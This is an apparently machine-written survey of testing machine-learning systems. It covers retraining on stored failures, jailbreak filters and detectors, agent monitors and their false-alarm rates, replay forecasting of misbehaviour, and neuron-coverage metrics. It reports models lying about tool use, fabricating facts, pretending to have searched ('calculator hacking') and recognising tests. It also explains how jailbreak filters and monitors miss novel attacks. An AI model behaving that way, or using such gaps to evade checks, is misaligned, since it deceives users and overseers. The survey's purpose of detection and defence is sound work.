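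Over time, more of the stored inputs will pass on every run. The new model may be better at that kind of task, or its developers may have trained it on the stored inputs, in which case a pass is weak evidence that it will handle similar inputs. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists comparable reasons for retiring a public test set: scores near the maximum, memorised answers, too many wrong labels and a change in how people use the system. It offers these as flexible guidelines, without numerical thresholds.

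In a private store of failure inputs, what to do with an input that is no longer useful depends on why. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, the correct answer to a refund request for a kettle bought 40 days ago changes from no to yes, so the tester should update the expected answer and measure the failure rate again. If the shop removes its refund tool, the tester can archive tests of that tool. An input that keeps passing may still catch a failure that returns, so running it less often is better than deleting it.

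A team can move some stored inputs to a reserve list and run a random tenth of the list on each new version. If a returning fault makes 20 of the listed inputs fail every time, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them and revealing the fault. A fault that affects only one input has a 10 percent chance of being found this way, so inputs whose failure could cause serious harm should stay in the set that runs on every version.

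## Training and filtering with stored failures

Developers can also use stored failures to help repair the system. They can add the failures to the training data, which changes the model itself, or use them to build a filter, a separate program that recognises similar inputs and blocks them before the model answers. Filters suit requests that the model should refuse. If a customer asks a fair question about a kettle and gets the wrong refund period, a filter could only block the question, while retraining could correct the answer.

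### Retraining on misclassified images

Dreossi and colleagues, who kept an error table for their artificial road scenes, also used the failures to retrain the car detector. Their loop has four steps:

1. Generate road scenes and run the detector on each.
2. Keep only the scenes that it gets wrong.
3. Add these to the original training set and train the network again.
4. Repeat with the retrained network.

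The generator places every car, so nobody has to label the new images. A scene counted as a failure if precision (the share of the detector's boxes that matched a car) or recall (the share of cars it found) was below 75 percent.

Dreossi and colleagues first trained the detector on 1,500 images, and it scored over 98 percent on both measures when tested on 750 ordinary images. They then collected 1,500 failures with each of four sampling methods, using half for training and half for testing. For comparison, they tried ordinary augmentation, which crops, mirrors and blurs existing training images. The scores below are for a test set that mixes failures from all four methods.

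| Added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Failures from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Failures from random sampling, kept at least 0.5 apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Failures from evenly spread sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Failures from adaptive sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 250 images chosen with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

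The error table gave about the same result as random sampling with a third as many images. Adaptive sampling, which adjusts to earlier results, hardly improved recall, perhaps because it tends to find similar failures.

Training on failures improved the scores more than ordinary augmentation did, but the comparison is uneven because the failures were new scenes, while ordinary augmentation only reworked old ones. A fairer test would have added 750 new scenes regardless of whether the detector failed on them. The test images also came from the original network's failures, which biases the comparison against that network.

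In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues ran the loop three times, adding different numbers of failures each time. Retraining didn't harm performance on the original test images, where the best third-round network raised precision from 98.5 to 99.7 percent and recall from 98.4 to 99.7 percent. But some earlier repairs weakened. On the first round's test failures, precision fell from 86 percent for the best second-round network to between 71 and 84 percent for the four third-round networks.

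Finding enough failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped a fourth round after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance, but that measure applies only to random sampling from this generator.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that includes this loop. For retraining, a user can pick images from the error table at random, pick the most similar ones, or generate new ones along the directions in which the failures vary most. The toolkit can also test a whole simulated vehicle. In one simulation, a neural network failed to recognise traffic cones because the car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed. The paper cites the 2018 results for the effect of retraining.

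### Retraining a language model on its own failures

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, repeatedly retrains a small language model that acts as a filter for larger models by labeling conversations as harmful or harmless. When the filter fails in a new way, other language models expand at least 30 examples into about 4,000. About half are harmful, and the rest are harmless but use the same style or topic.

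The current model then judges each example eight times. An example is "hard" if the model gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 80 percent or less. Sangfor keeps all the hard examples and a smaller number of easy ones, with proportionally more from whichever label the model handles better. It then trains a fresh copy of the base model on the examples kept from all rounds.

The easy examples were necessary. The table shows the share of harmful requests caught, and then the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, for two kinds of failure.

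| New examples used in training | Gambling advice | Harmful requests framed as role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.6% / 17.8% | 97.4% / 66.9% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% / 8.8% | 89.4% / 3.1% |
| Hard examples and some easy ones | 98.9% / 1.5% | 97.7% / 1.7% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% / 2.0% | 97.6% / 1.4% |

Ming and colleagues explain that the hard examples mostly share one label. The original model missed most gambling requests, so most of its hard examples there were harmful, and a model trained only on those tends to label inputs as harmful. They say that dropping the easy examples lowered the F1 score by 8 to 9 points in both cases. For role-play, however, the printed F1 score of 89.37 is the same as the catch rate, and the two rates in the table imply a score of about 93.6, so the loss was probably closer to 5 points.

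Over six rounds, the model's F1 scores rose by 0.1 to 3.0 points on five general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 on a sixth. Retraining therefore didn't harm the model's ordinary work. But that work is only screening, so the result doesn't show whether retraining a general chatbot on its failures would make it worse at, say, mathematics.

### Filters built from a few failures

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had already tested the approach Sangfor uses, expanding a few failures into many. The failures were jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, and came from six strategies. For each strategy, a language model summarised how an observed jailbreak worked, then made 1,000 attempts to apply the same method to other harmful requests.

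Peng and colleagues used the results to build five defences: text patterns, a simple classifier, examples in the prompt of an existing safety model, a reminder added to the user's message, and further training of the safety model. Further training worked best. After one observed example per strategy, it cut the rate of successful attacks by 99.6 percent on new prompts that used the same strategies and by 93.6 percent on prompts that used altered versions of them. For instance, the safety model was trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or number codes and then tested on requests in Morse code. Text patterns also worked well on the original strategies, but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions.

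The expansion accounted for much of the improvement. When the safety model trained on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, 12 percent of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3 percent when it trained on the full set of variants. But these variants can be faulty. One was supposed to ask for something dangerous but instead asked how to make an emergency warning signal from household items, so a filter trained to block it would learn to block a harmless request.

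All five defences made the system refuse a larger share of harmless prompts, although Peng and colleagues describe the increase for the retrained safety model as minimal. They had set its threshold to keep refusals on the training prompts at their previous level. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the safety model may wrongly block more requests from other users.

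A filter also needs updating. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained one on a month of prompts and ran it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. They then retrained the filter every week on its own labels. They set the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, which would still wrongly block 1,000 of every million. At that setting, weekly retraining cut the misses from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent, and using human labels instead did no better.

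These results depend on new jailbreaks resembling old ones. Of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset, 3,000 came from 76 templates. Each template was combined with many harmful requests, so the filter's inputs often repeated an earlier template. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that self-labelling fails on completely new attacks.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself when it detects an unusual prompt. The filter adapted to unseen jailbreaks in a median of two update steps and kept its earlier performance. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation, it never started to adapt, because the text looked ordinary.

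### Splitting the store by failure family

Passing a training input is weak evidence that a model will pass other inputs, so developers need to keep some failures out of training to measure general improvement. The training inputs are still useful as regression tests.

Suppose the shop's customer-service agent has 100 stored failures in three families, and each input fails on every run. Retraining on some of a family's inputs fixes 90 percent of the other inputs in that family, but far fewer in families left out of the retraining.

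| Family | Stored failures | Fixed if the family was in training | Fixed if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second refund for one order | 40 | 90% | 10% |
| Refund after the deadline | 40 | 90% | 25% |
| Wrong rules for gift cards | 20 | 90% | 40% |

If the developer splits the 100 inputs at random, both halves will almost certainly contain all three families, and the developer will find about 90 percent fixed. If the developer instead holds out each family in turn and trains on the other two, they will find 4 + 10 + 8 = 22 fixed out of 100. The random split correctly estimates how well the repair works on other versions of known failures, but it is about four times too high as an estimate for new kinds of failure.

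Sangfor's results show a similar difference with real prompts. Ming and colleagues tested every version of the model on all six families, including those it hadn't trained on yet. The figures are F1 scores.

| Family, in order of training | Original model | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
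| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Gambling advice | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier families raised the score on the next family by 3 to 11 points, and training on that family then added another 11 to 74. The scores in the last column may be slightly inflated, because Sangfor trains a version further or generates new data if it scores below 95 on the new family.

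Training that raises a model's scores on known families can lower its score on a new one. In the fifth round, Sangfor added a second stage of training on all the data collected so far. Scores rose on all five families in that data, but the score on requests written in mathematical symbols, which the model hadn't trained on yet, fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much ordinary train-test splits overstate performance. Using 18 public datasets, he trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal values, and scored them by the chance that a malicious prompt ranks above a harmless one. For one model, the score was 99.6 percent when each dataset contributed to both training and testing, and 91.2 percent when he tested on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

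Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could succeed by recognising where a prompt came from. But the gap also appeared in mixed datasets, where accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent in the worst case. Some of the drop in the overall score may come from combining the outputs of separately trained classifiers, which may not use the same scale. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

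He found that, with whole datasets held out of training, the classifier caught 71.2 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of harmless prompts. A higher threshold reduced wrong flags to 3.7 percent but also reduced jailbreaks caught to 59.5 percent.

Holding out one family of attacks is a weak test of a detector if a similar family remains in the training data. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a classifier detected three held-out types almost perfectly, but all three belonged to the same larger group, so similar prompts were still in the training data. Detection was worse for more distinctive types. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a detector could recognise an unseen attack if it had trained on another from the same group, but failed if the whole group was new. The same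 problem can occur with images. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on one method of altering images averaged 99.8 percent accuracy on similar methods, but its F1 score was 84 percent on a method based on physical changes.

Some defences do transfer well. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught at least 99.9 percent of the attacks every time with no false alarms. But all four families try to make a model reveal its system prompt, so they may have much in common. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that adjusts selected parts of the language model itself. After training only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4 percent of attacks on average, against 96.6 percent when the training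 data also included two families of jailbreak. It let through 98.5 percent of benign prompts but had an over-refusal rate of 10.3 percent.

A tester can use the parent seed and category in each record to split the stored failures into training and held-out sets. All descendants of one seed should go in the same set, and so should families that probably share a cause. The tester also has to keep the held-out families away from any model that writes new training examples. Even then, the held-out families gradually become less useful if developers keep using scores on them to choose between versions. The team then needs kinds of failures that aren't yet in the store.

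## Finding failures after deployment

Live use often reveals new kinds of failure, because users send inputs that no tester thought of. The mix of inputs also changes. In January, a shop's customer-service agent may get far more questions about returning gifts than it got in testing. The system can change even if the model's weights stay fixed, because the developer may edit the system prompt, a supplier may change a tool, or someone may replace the refund policy document.

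Failure rates can change without a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT from week to week. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also edited the system prompt during these deployments, and some of the weekly variation is probably chance because the failures are rare.

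### From a live failure to a stored test

Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool starts returning data that is up to a day old. A customer asks for a refund in the morning and gets one, then writes again in the evening to ask where the money is. The tool shows no refund, so the agent issues another. Testing missed this because the stub always returned current data.

Changing an agent may not prevent failures caused by faulty tools. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with 12 types of tool fault, including timeouts and out-of-date values. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using wrong data. Retrying the tool call raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from as little as 30 percent to 100 percent. With out-of-date values, it succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of 10, whichever fix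 was tried.

The double refund is also hard to notice. The rule described earlier detects two refunds in one run, but these happened in separate conversations, and the customer has little reason to complain. If the shop handles 200,000 conversations a month and 1 in 10,000 contains this failure, there are about 20 cases a month. Someone who reads 2,000 of those conversations at random has an 18 percent chance of seeing one.

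A targeted search takes less reading. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that runs programmed searches, which take little compute, over an agent's logs and then has a fast language model check only the matches. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out data worth evaluating. At the shop, a search for order numbers with two refunds would find nearly every case, but someone would first have to think of searching for that.

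Users' reactions can reveal failures that nobody thought to search for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to judge whether ChatGPT had caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user complained about the lost data.

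This method misses failures that don't upset the user, probably including the double refund. It can also catch failures by luck. In one possible scam, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card. The method caught it because the judge classified the distress in the message as the user's own.

The next step after detection is triage, which means deciding which failures to work on. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) automates this for small language models. The system separates failing logs from passing ones, groups the failures by type and labels each group as fixable by training or external. It then sends new inputs to the deployed model to check that each weakness is systematic. The double refund would probably count as external, since the tool supplied the wrong data. If a team followed up only the fixable groups, the shop would keep paying twice. Ranking groups by size would drop rare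 but serious failures, so it helps to set a separate priority for human review, as *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) does when turning live failures into regression tests.

The tester also has to remove personal data, but this can stop the failure from recurring. Without an order number, for example, the agent can't look up the order. Replacing each detail with an invented one in the same format usually works, as long as the tester uses the same replacement everywhere. If the agent confused two customers with the same surname, their invented surnames must also match. The tester can't use some other conversations because the users haven't agreed to this use of them.

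Next, the tester tries to reproduce the failure. Sending the customer's messages again won't reproduce it, because the lookup tool now shows both refunds. The harness has to return the response that the tool gave that evening, and if nobody logged it, the tester may be unable to reproduce the failure. Chawla and Koul replay recorded responses for this reason. *TraceDance* avoids running the tools by giving a model the recorded context and asking only for its next response. That tests one decision, but it doesn't show whether a new model would have got into the same situation. Testers can also miss intermittent failures if they repeat the input too few times.

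Minimisation works as described earlier, but the out-of-date tool response is now part of the input. The shortened test must also keep the morning's refund in the stub's true records. Once stored, the case can lead to others. *ProbeAgent* (2026) presents a system that turns explanations of observed failures into new executable tests. If the explanation is out-of-date data, the shop could test an order that the customer has since cancelled.

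Some failures are lost at each step from detection to storage. Suppose the shop detects 8 of the 20 double refunds and keeps 6 after triage. If it has permission to use 5 of these and can reproduce 3, it stores only 15 percent of the failures. The process favours failures that annoy users, match an existing rule or recur often, so the stored cases are poor evidence of which failures are most common in use.

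### Automatic detection in agents

Checking an agent while it works can stop a failure before it does damage. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested several such checks on 2,823 runs of agents that used small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey deliberately caused most of the failures in these runs.

One check is a statistical monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of the agent's next step, such as its wording and response time. It keeps a running score,

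S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ),

where z_t measures how surprising step t was and κ is a fixed allowance. If κ is 0.5 and every step has a surprise of 0.7, the score rises by 0.2 a step and passes an alarm threshold of 1.5 on the eighth step. The monitor can therefore detect slow drift that no single step would reveal, but it may need several steps to do so.

A second check uses ordinary code to recalculate the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. Dubey also tried adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call. The judge in the last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which he tested on a separate set of examples.

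| Check | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Language-model judge | 55% | 5% |

If 1 percent of 10,000 live runs fail, these rates imply that the monitor would flag 54 failures and 1,683 healthy runs, so only 3 percent of its alarms would be real. About 10 percent of the judge's alarms would be real. The coded checks look much better, and they again raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs in a later test. But zero false alarms in 127 runs is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent, which would produce about 230 false alarms alongside 96 real ones.

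The coded checks also work only on tasks that have a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls. They would miss the double refund, because the agent made the right calls and its answer matched the data it received.

The monitor and the judge missed different failures. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18 percent of the cases with corrupted context, all of which the monitor caught. Using both would cover more kinds of failure but would also combine their false alarms.

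The monitor needs recalibrating for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on Qwen2.5 and used it on Llama 3.1, it flagged 75 percent of healthy runs. It also did badly on an outside collection of agent runs, where 61 percent of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first mistake. With the threshold set to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught 4.8 percent of the failed runs, no better than flagging runs at random.

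Detection was still useful for repair. Dubey restarted each flagged run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This turned 45 percent of failures into successes, compared with 16 percent for a control that simply sampled again, and raised overall success from 52 to 73 percent.

### Replaying past conversations before a release

Developers can also use live conversations that didn't fail. OpenAI described a way of doing this in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues later tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series. It works as follows:

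1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for every known kind, and use the graders to forecast how often each will occur.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

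The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information before the analysis. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex. The forecasts therefore don't cover some of the settings where a failure could do the most damage.

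Replay predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right about the direction in 12 of 13 cases and the test set in 7. Three of the test set's six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the test set couldn't show a change.

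Predicting the actual rates was harder. The table gives seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Signs of recognising a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
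| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). That average depends heavily on a few common failures. The forecasts would have scored better than the assumption if fabricated facts had been left out, and worse by a much wider margin if lying about tools had been left out. Replay was more useful in the 11 categories where failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer forecast in 8 of them.

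The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, but they improved the method and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. One error had given replay an unfair advantage by listing GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

Calculator hacking shows that finding a failure is different from estimating its rate. The model opens its web browser to do a calculation, then behaves as if it had searched for information. This began with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. OpenAI then tracked it as a category, but the forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. Those differences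 remained when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

Realistic inputs also make a model less likely to detect that it is being tested. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conversations from ordinary evaluations.

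Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. For Codex, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 recorded runs by its own employees. The imitator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. An examiner model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, but only 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator lacked the extra information. GPT-5.4 was both imitator and examiner, so a different examiner might detect flaws that this one missed.

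Replay can also miss failures that are rare or that take several turns to develop, since it generates only one answer per conversation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. New features may introduce failures that no past conversation could trigger.

Researchers without access to OpenAI's private conversations can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five OpenAI models. The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of 11. That is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to show a modest improvement between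 releases.

The forecasts were worse for failures linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The size of this gap is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across eight kinds of misalignment, including those six. An outsider would normally have to judge without seeing the model's written reasoning, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error only to 4.0.

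They also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that Anthropic's Petri had also tested, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This may mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency to misbehave, or that common failures dominate Petri's overall scores as well.

### Testing for features seen in live data

Replay can only use inputs that someone has already sent. If live inputs have a feature that is rare in the test set, a tester can generate more inputs with that feature. Suppose a bank's digit reader was trained on neat handwriting, but its customers write with thick, slanted strokes. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents DeepAtash, a tool that takes target ranges for features such as stroke thickness and slant. It mutates inputs to bring them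 into those ranges, while looking for failures and keeping the inputs different from each other.

This is narrower than Rainbow Teaming, which fills a grid with one failure per cell, because the tester wants many failures from one cell for retraining. Zohdinasab tested DeepAtash on handwritten digits and film reviews. A version for self-driving cars, DeepAtash-LR, uses a quick statistical model to estimate which road scenes are worth simulating in full. Retraining on the generated inputs improved the systems on the targeted features without making them worse elsewhere.

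Someone still has to notice the new feature and define a way to measure it, which is easy for stroke thickness but has no obvious solution for a customer's sarcasm. Zohdinasab's later tool, DeepTheia, extracts features automatically from a neural network. This removes the manual work but can make the features harder to interpret.

Retraining takes time, and an earlier tool tried to correct failures as they happened. InputReflector, which Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, designed for small image classifiers, measures the distance d from each new image to the nearest training image. It compares d with two limits:

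- If d is below K_in, the image is ordinary and the classifier handles it as usual.
- If d is between K_in and K_out, the image is a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, such as a blurred dress. The tool finds a training image with a similar meaning and uses its label.
- If d is above K_out, the image is probably outside the classifier's task, so the tool alerts a person.

In one example, the classifier read an unusually thick 7 as a 1, and InputReflector matched the image to a 7 from the training set. Xiao and colleagues report that InputReflector recognised 75.53 percent of the unfamiliar forms and that accuracy was 30.78 percent higher than with the original networks. But the tool learned to measure the distance between images from chosen edits such as blurring, so it may misjudge other changes. Because it replaces wrong answers before anyone sees them, the system should also log each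 original image and answer for the failure store.

### Reports from outside the company

People with no access to a company's logs find many failures. Through a bug bounty, the company can pay them for reports that meet its rules. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous requests. Bounties attract skilled testers, but only to the failures the company has decided to pay for, which would rarely include a chatbot giving the wrong refund period.

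In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system for reporting flaws, based on practice in software security. It would include a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a way to send reports to every company affected. Sharing reports would be especially useful for language models, because a prompt that makes one company's model fail often works on other companies' models.

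Public databases cover a wider range of harm. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw heavily on news reports. They help testers learn what kinds of failure to look for, but an entry rarely includes the full prompt, model version and settings, so a tester usually has to reconstruct the failure before turning it into a regression test. The number of entries also depends on what journalists choose to cover, so it doesn't measure how often systems fail.

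Publishing failure inputs would let other developers test their systems and let independent researchers check a company's claim that it has fixed a fault. It could also help developers build defences faster, since Peng and colleagues built effective filters from one example of each attack strategy. But attackers can use the same inputs, and most of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues studied reused a small set of templates. Published inputs can also end up in training data, which makes them less useful as tests.

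The case for publishing failure inputs is strongest for ordinary wrong answers, because nobody gains much by making an agent misstate a refund period. But anyone could take money with a message that reliably produces a second refund. For such inputs, and for prompts that produce dangerous instructions, the finder can publish the type and rate of failure and give the exact text only to the affected developers.

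Security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a software fault before they publish the details. A deadline is harder to apply to a language model, because retraining may block one wording of a harmful input and leave similar wordings working. Before agreeing to publication, the developer should test the repair on variants of the input that were not used in retraining.

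## Coverage measured inside the network

Stored failures and live conversations supply test inputs but don't show how much of a model's behaviour the tests have missed. A neural network runs nearly all its code on every input, so researchers measure coverage from the values its neurons compute instead of counting lines of code. This requires access to those values.

If a coverage score measures thoroughness, a test suite with a high score should reveal more kinds of failure than a suite of the same size with a low score. Most of the evidence is against this, although some scores do distinguish varied suites from repetitive ones.

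### Five scores for one small layer

Neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the simplest. For a test suite T, it is

NC(T) = |{n : aₙ(x) > t for at least one x in T}| / N,

where aₙ(x) is the value that neuron n computes for input x, t is a threshold that the tester chooses, and N is the number of neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the suite has three inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
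|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input A activates only neuron 1, so coverage is 25 percent. Input B also activates neuron 2, which raises coverage to 50 percent, and input C adds nothing. With a threshold of 0.25, neuron 4 also counts as activated and the suite's coverage is 75 percent. With a threshold of 0.75, only neuron 1 counts and coverage is 25 percent.

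K-multisection neuron coverage is finer. It takes the range of values that each neuron produced on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σₙ (sections of neuron n that T reaches) / (k × N).

If every neuron in the example ranges from 0 to 1 and k is 4, the inputs reach two sections each for neurons 1, 2 and 4, and one for neuron 3. That makes 7 of 16 sections, or 44 percent. Two related scores cover values outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage counts values below the minimum or above the maximum, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only values above the maximum.

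Top-k neuron coverage ignores the size of the values and looks at their order within a layer:

TKNC(T) = |{n : n is among the k highest in its layer for at least one x in T}| / N.

Neuron 1 has the highest value for all three inputs, so with k = 1 the score is 25 percent. With k = 2, neurons 2 and 4 also count and the score is 75 percent. A variant called top-k neuron patterns counts the different combinations of top neurons. With k = 2 there are two combinations, neurons 1 and 4 and neurons 1 and 2.

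Sign-sign coverage uses pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. It adapts a rule for ordinary software, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The tests cover a pair (a, b) if they include two inputs for which a changes sign, every other neuron in a's layer keeps its sign, and b changes sign in the next layer. The score is

SSC(T) = (pairs that T covers) / (all pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers).

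This measure is slow to calculate because the tester has to compare inputs two at a time, and 10,000 inputs form about 50 million pairs. Also, two natural inputs will rarely differ in the sign of just one neuron in a wide layer.

NLC, short for neural coverage, measures how much the neurons in each layer vary and how much they vary together:

NLC(T) = Σ over layers Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov is the covariance of two neurons' values across the test suite. The score for the example is about 0.12. It isn't a percentage and has no fixed maximum. It can also fall when the suite grows. A fourth input whose values were the averages of the first three would lower the score to 0.09. The other four scores can never fall when a tester adds inputs, so larger suites tend to score higher on them whatever the inputs are.

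### Results on image models

Critics soon noticed that a few images can bring neuron coverage close to its maximum. For a digit classifier, 25 images picked at random from the MNIST test set are enough. The other 9,975 can then add almost nothing to the score, even if some of them reveal new mistakes.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test suite. They took existing adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards images for activating a wider range of neurons. The resulting suites had higher coverage but revealed fewer defects. The images also looked less natural, and the networks' wrong answers were concentrated in fewer classes.

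Earlier papers defended coverage by showing that it rises when a tester adds adversarial images to a suite. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that the rise could come simply from having more images. They demonstrated this using ResNet-20, a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. A suite of 5,000 ordinary images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83 percent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.50 percent.

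Their main experiment therefore compared suites of equal size. For each of nine combinations of network and dataset, they made 500 suites of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, each a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They then checked whether suites with a larger share of adversarial inputs, or of inputs the network got wrong, had higher coverage. The five scores based on individual neurons or their rank in a layer generally had no moderate or strong positive correlation with either share. The best of the five was strong neuron activation coverage, which is based on unusually high neuron values.

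Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of the main experiment because it takes too long to compute, and examined it only in a smaller one. The main results therefore don't show whether it behaves the same way.

### The case for keeping the scores

Defenders of coverage can reasonably object to judging it only by its correlation with the share of adversarial inputs. A suite of 1,000 nearly identical adversarial images would have the highest possible share, yet it might reveal only one weakness. Code coverage isn't meant to measure the share of failing tests either. But this objection doesn't explain Harel-Canada and colleagues' result that pushing coverage up led to fewer defects.

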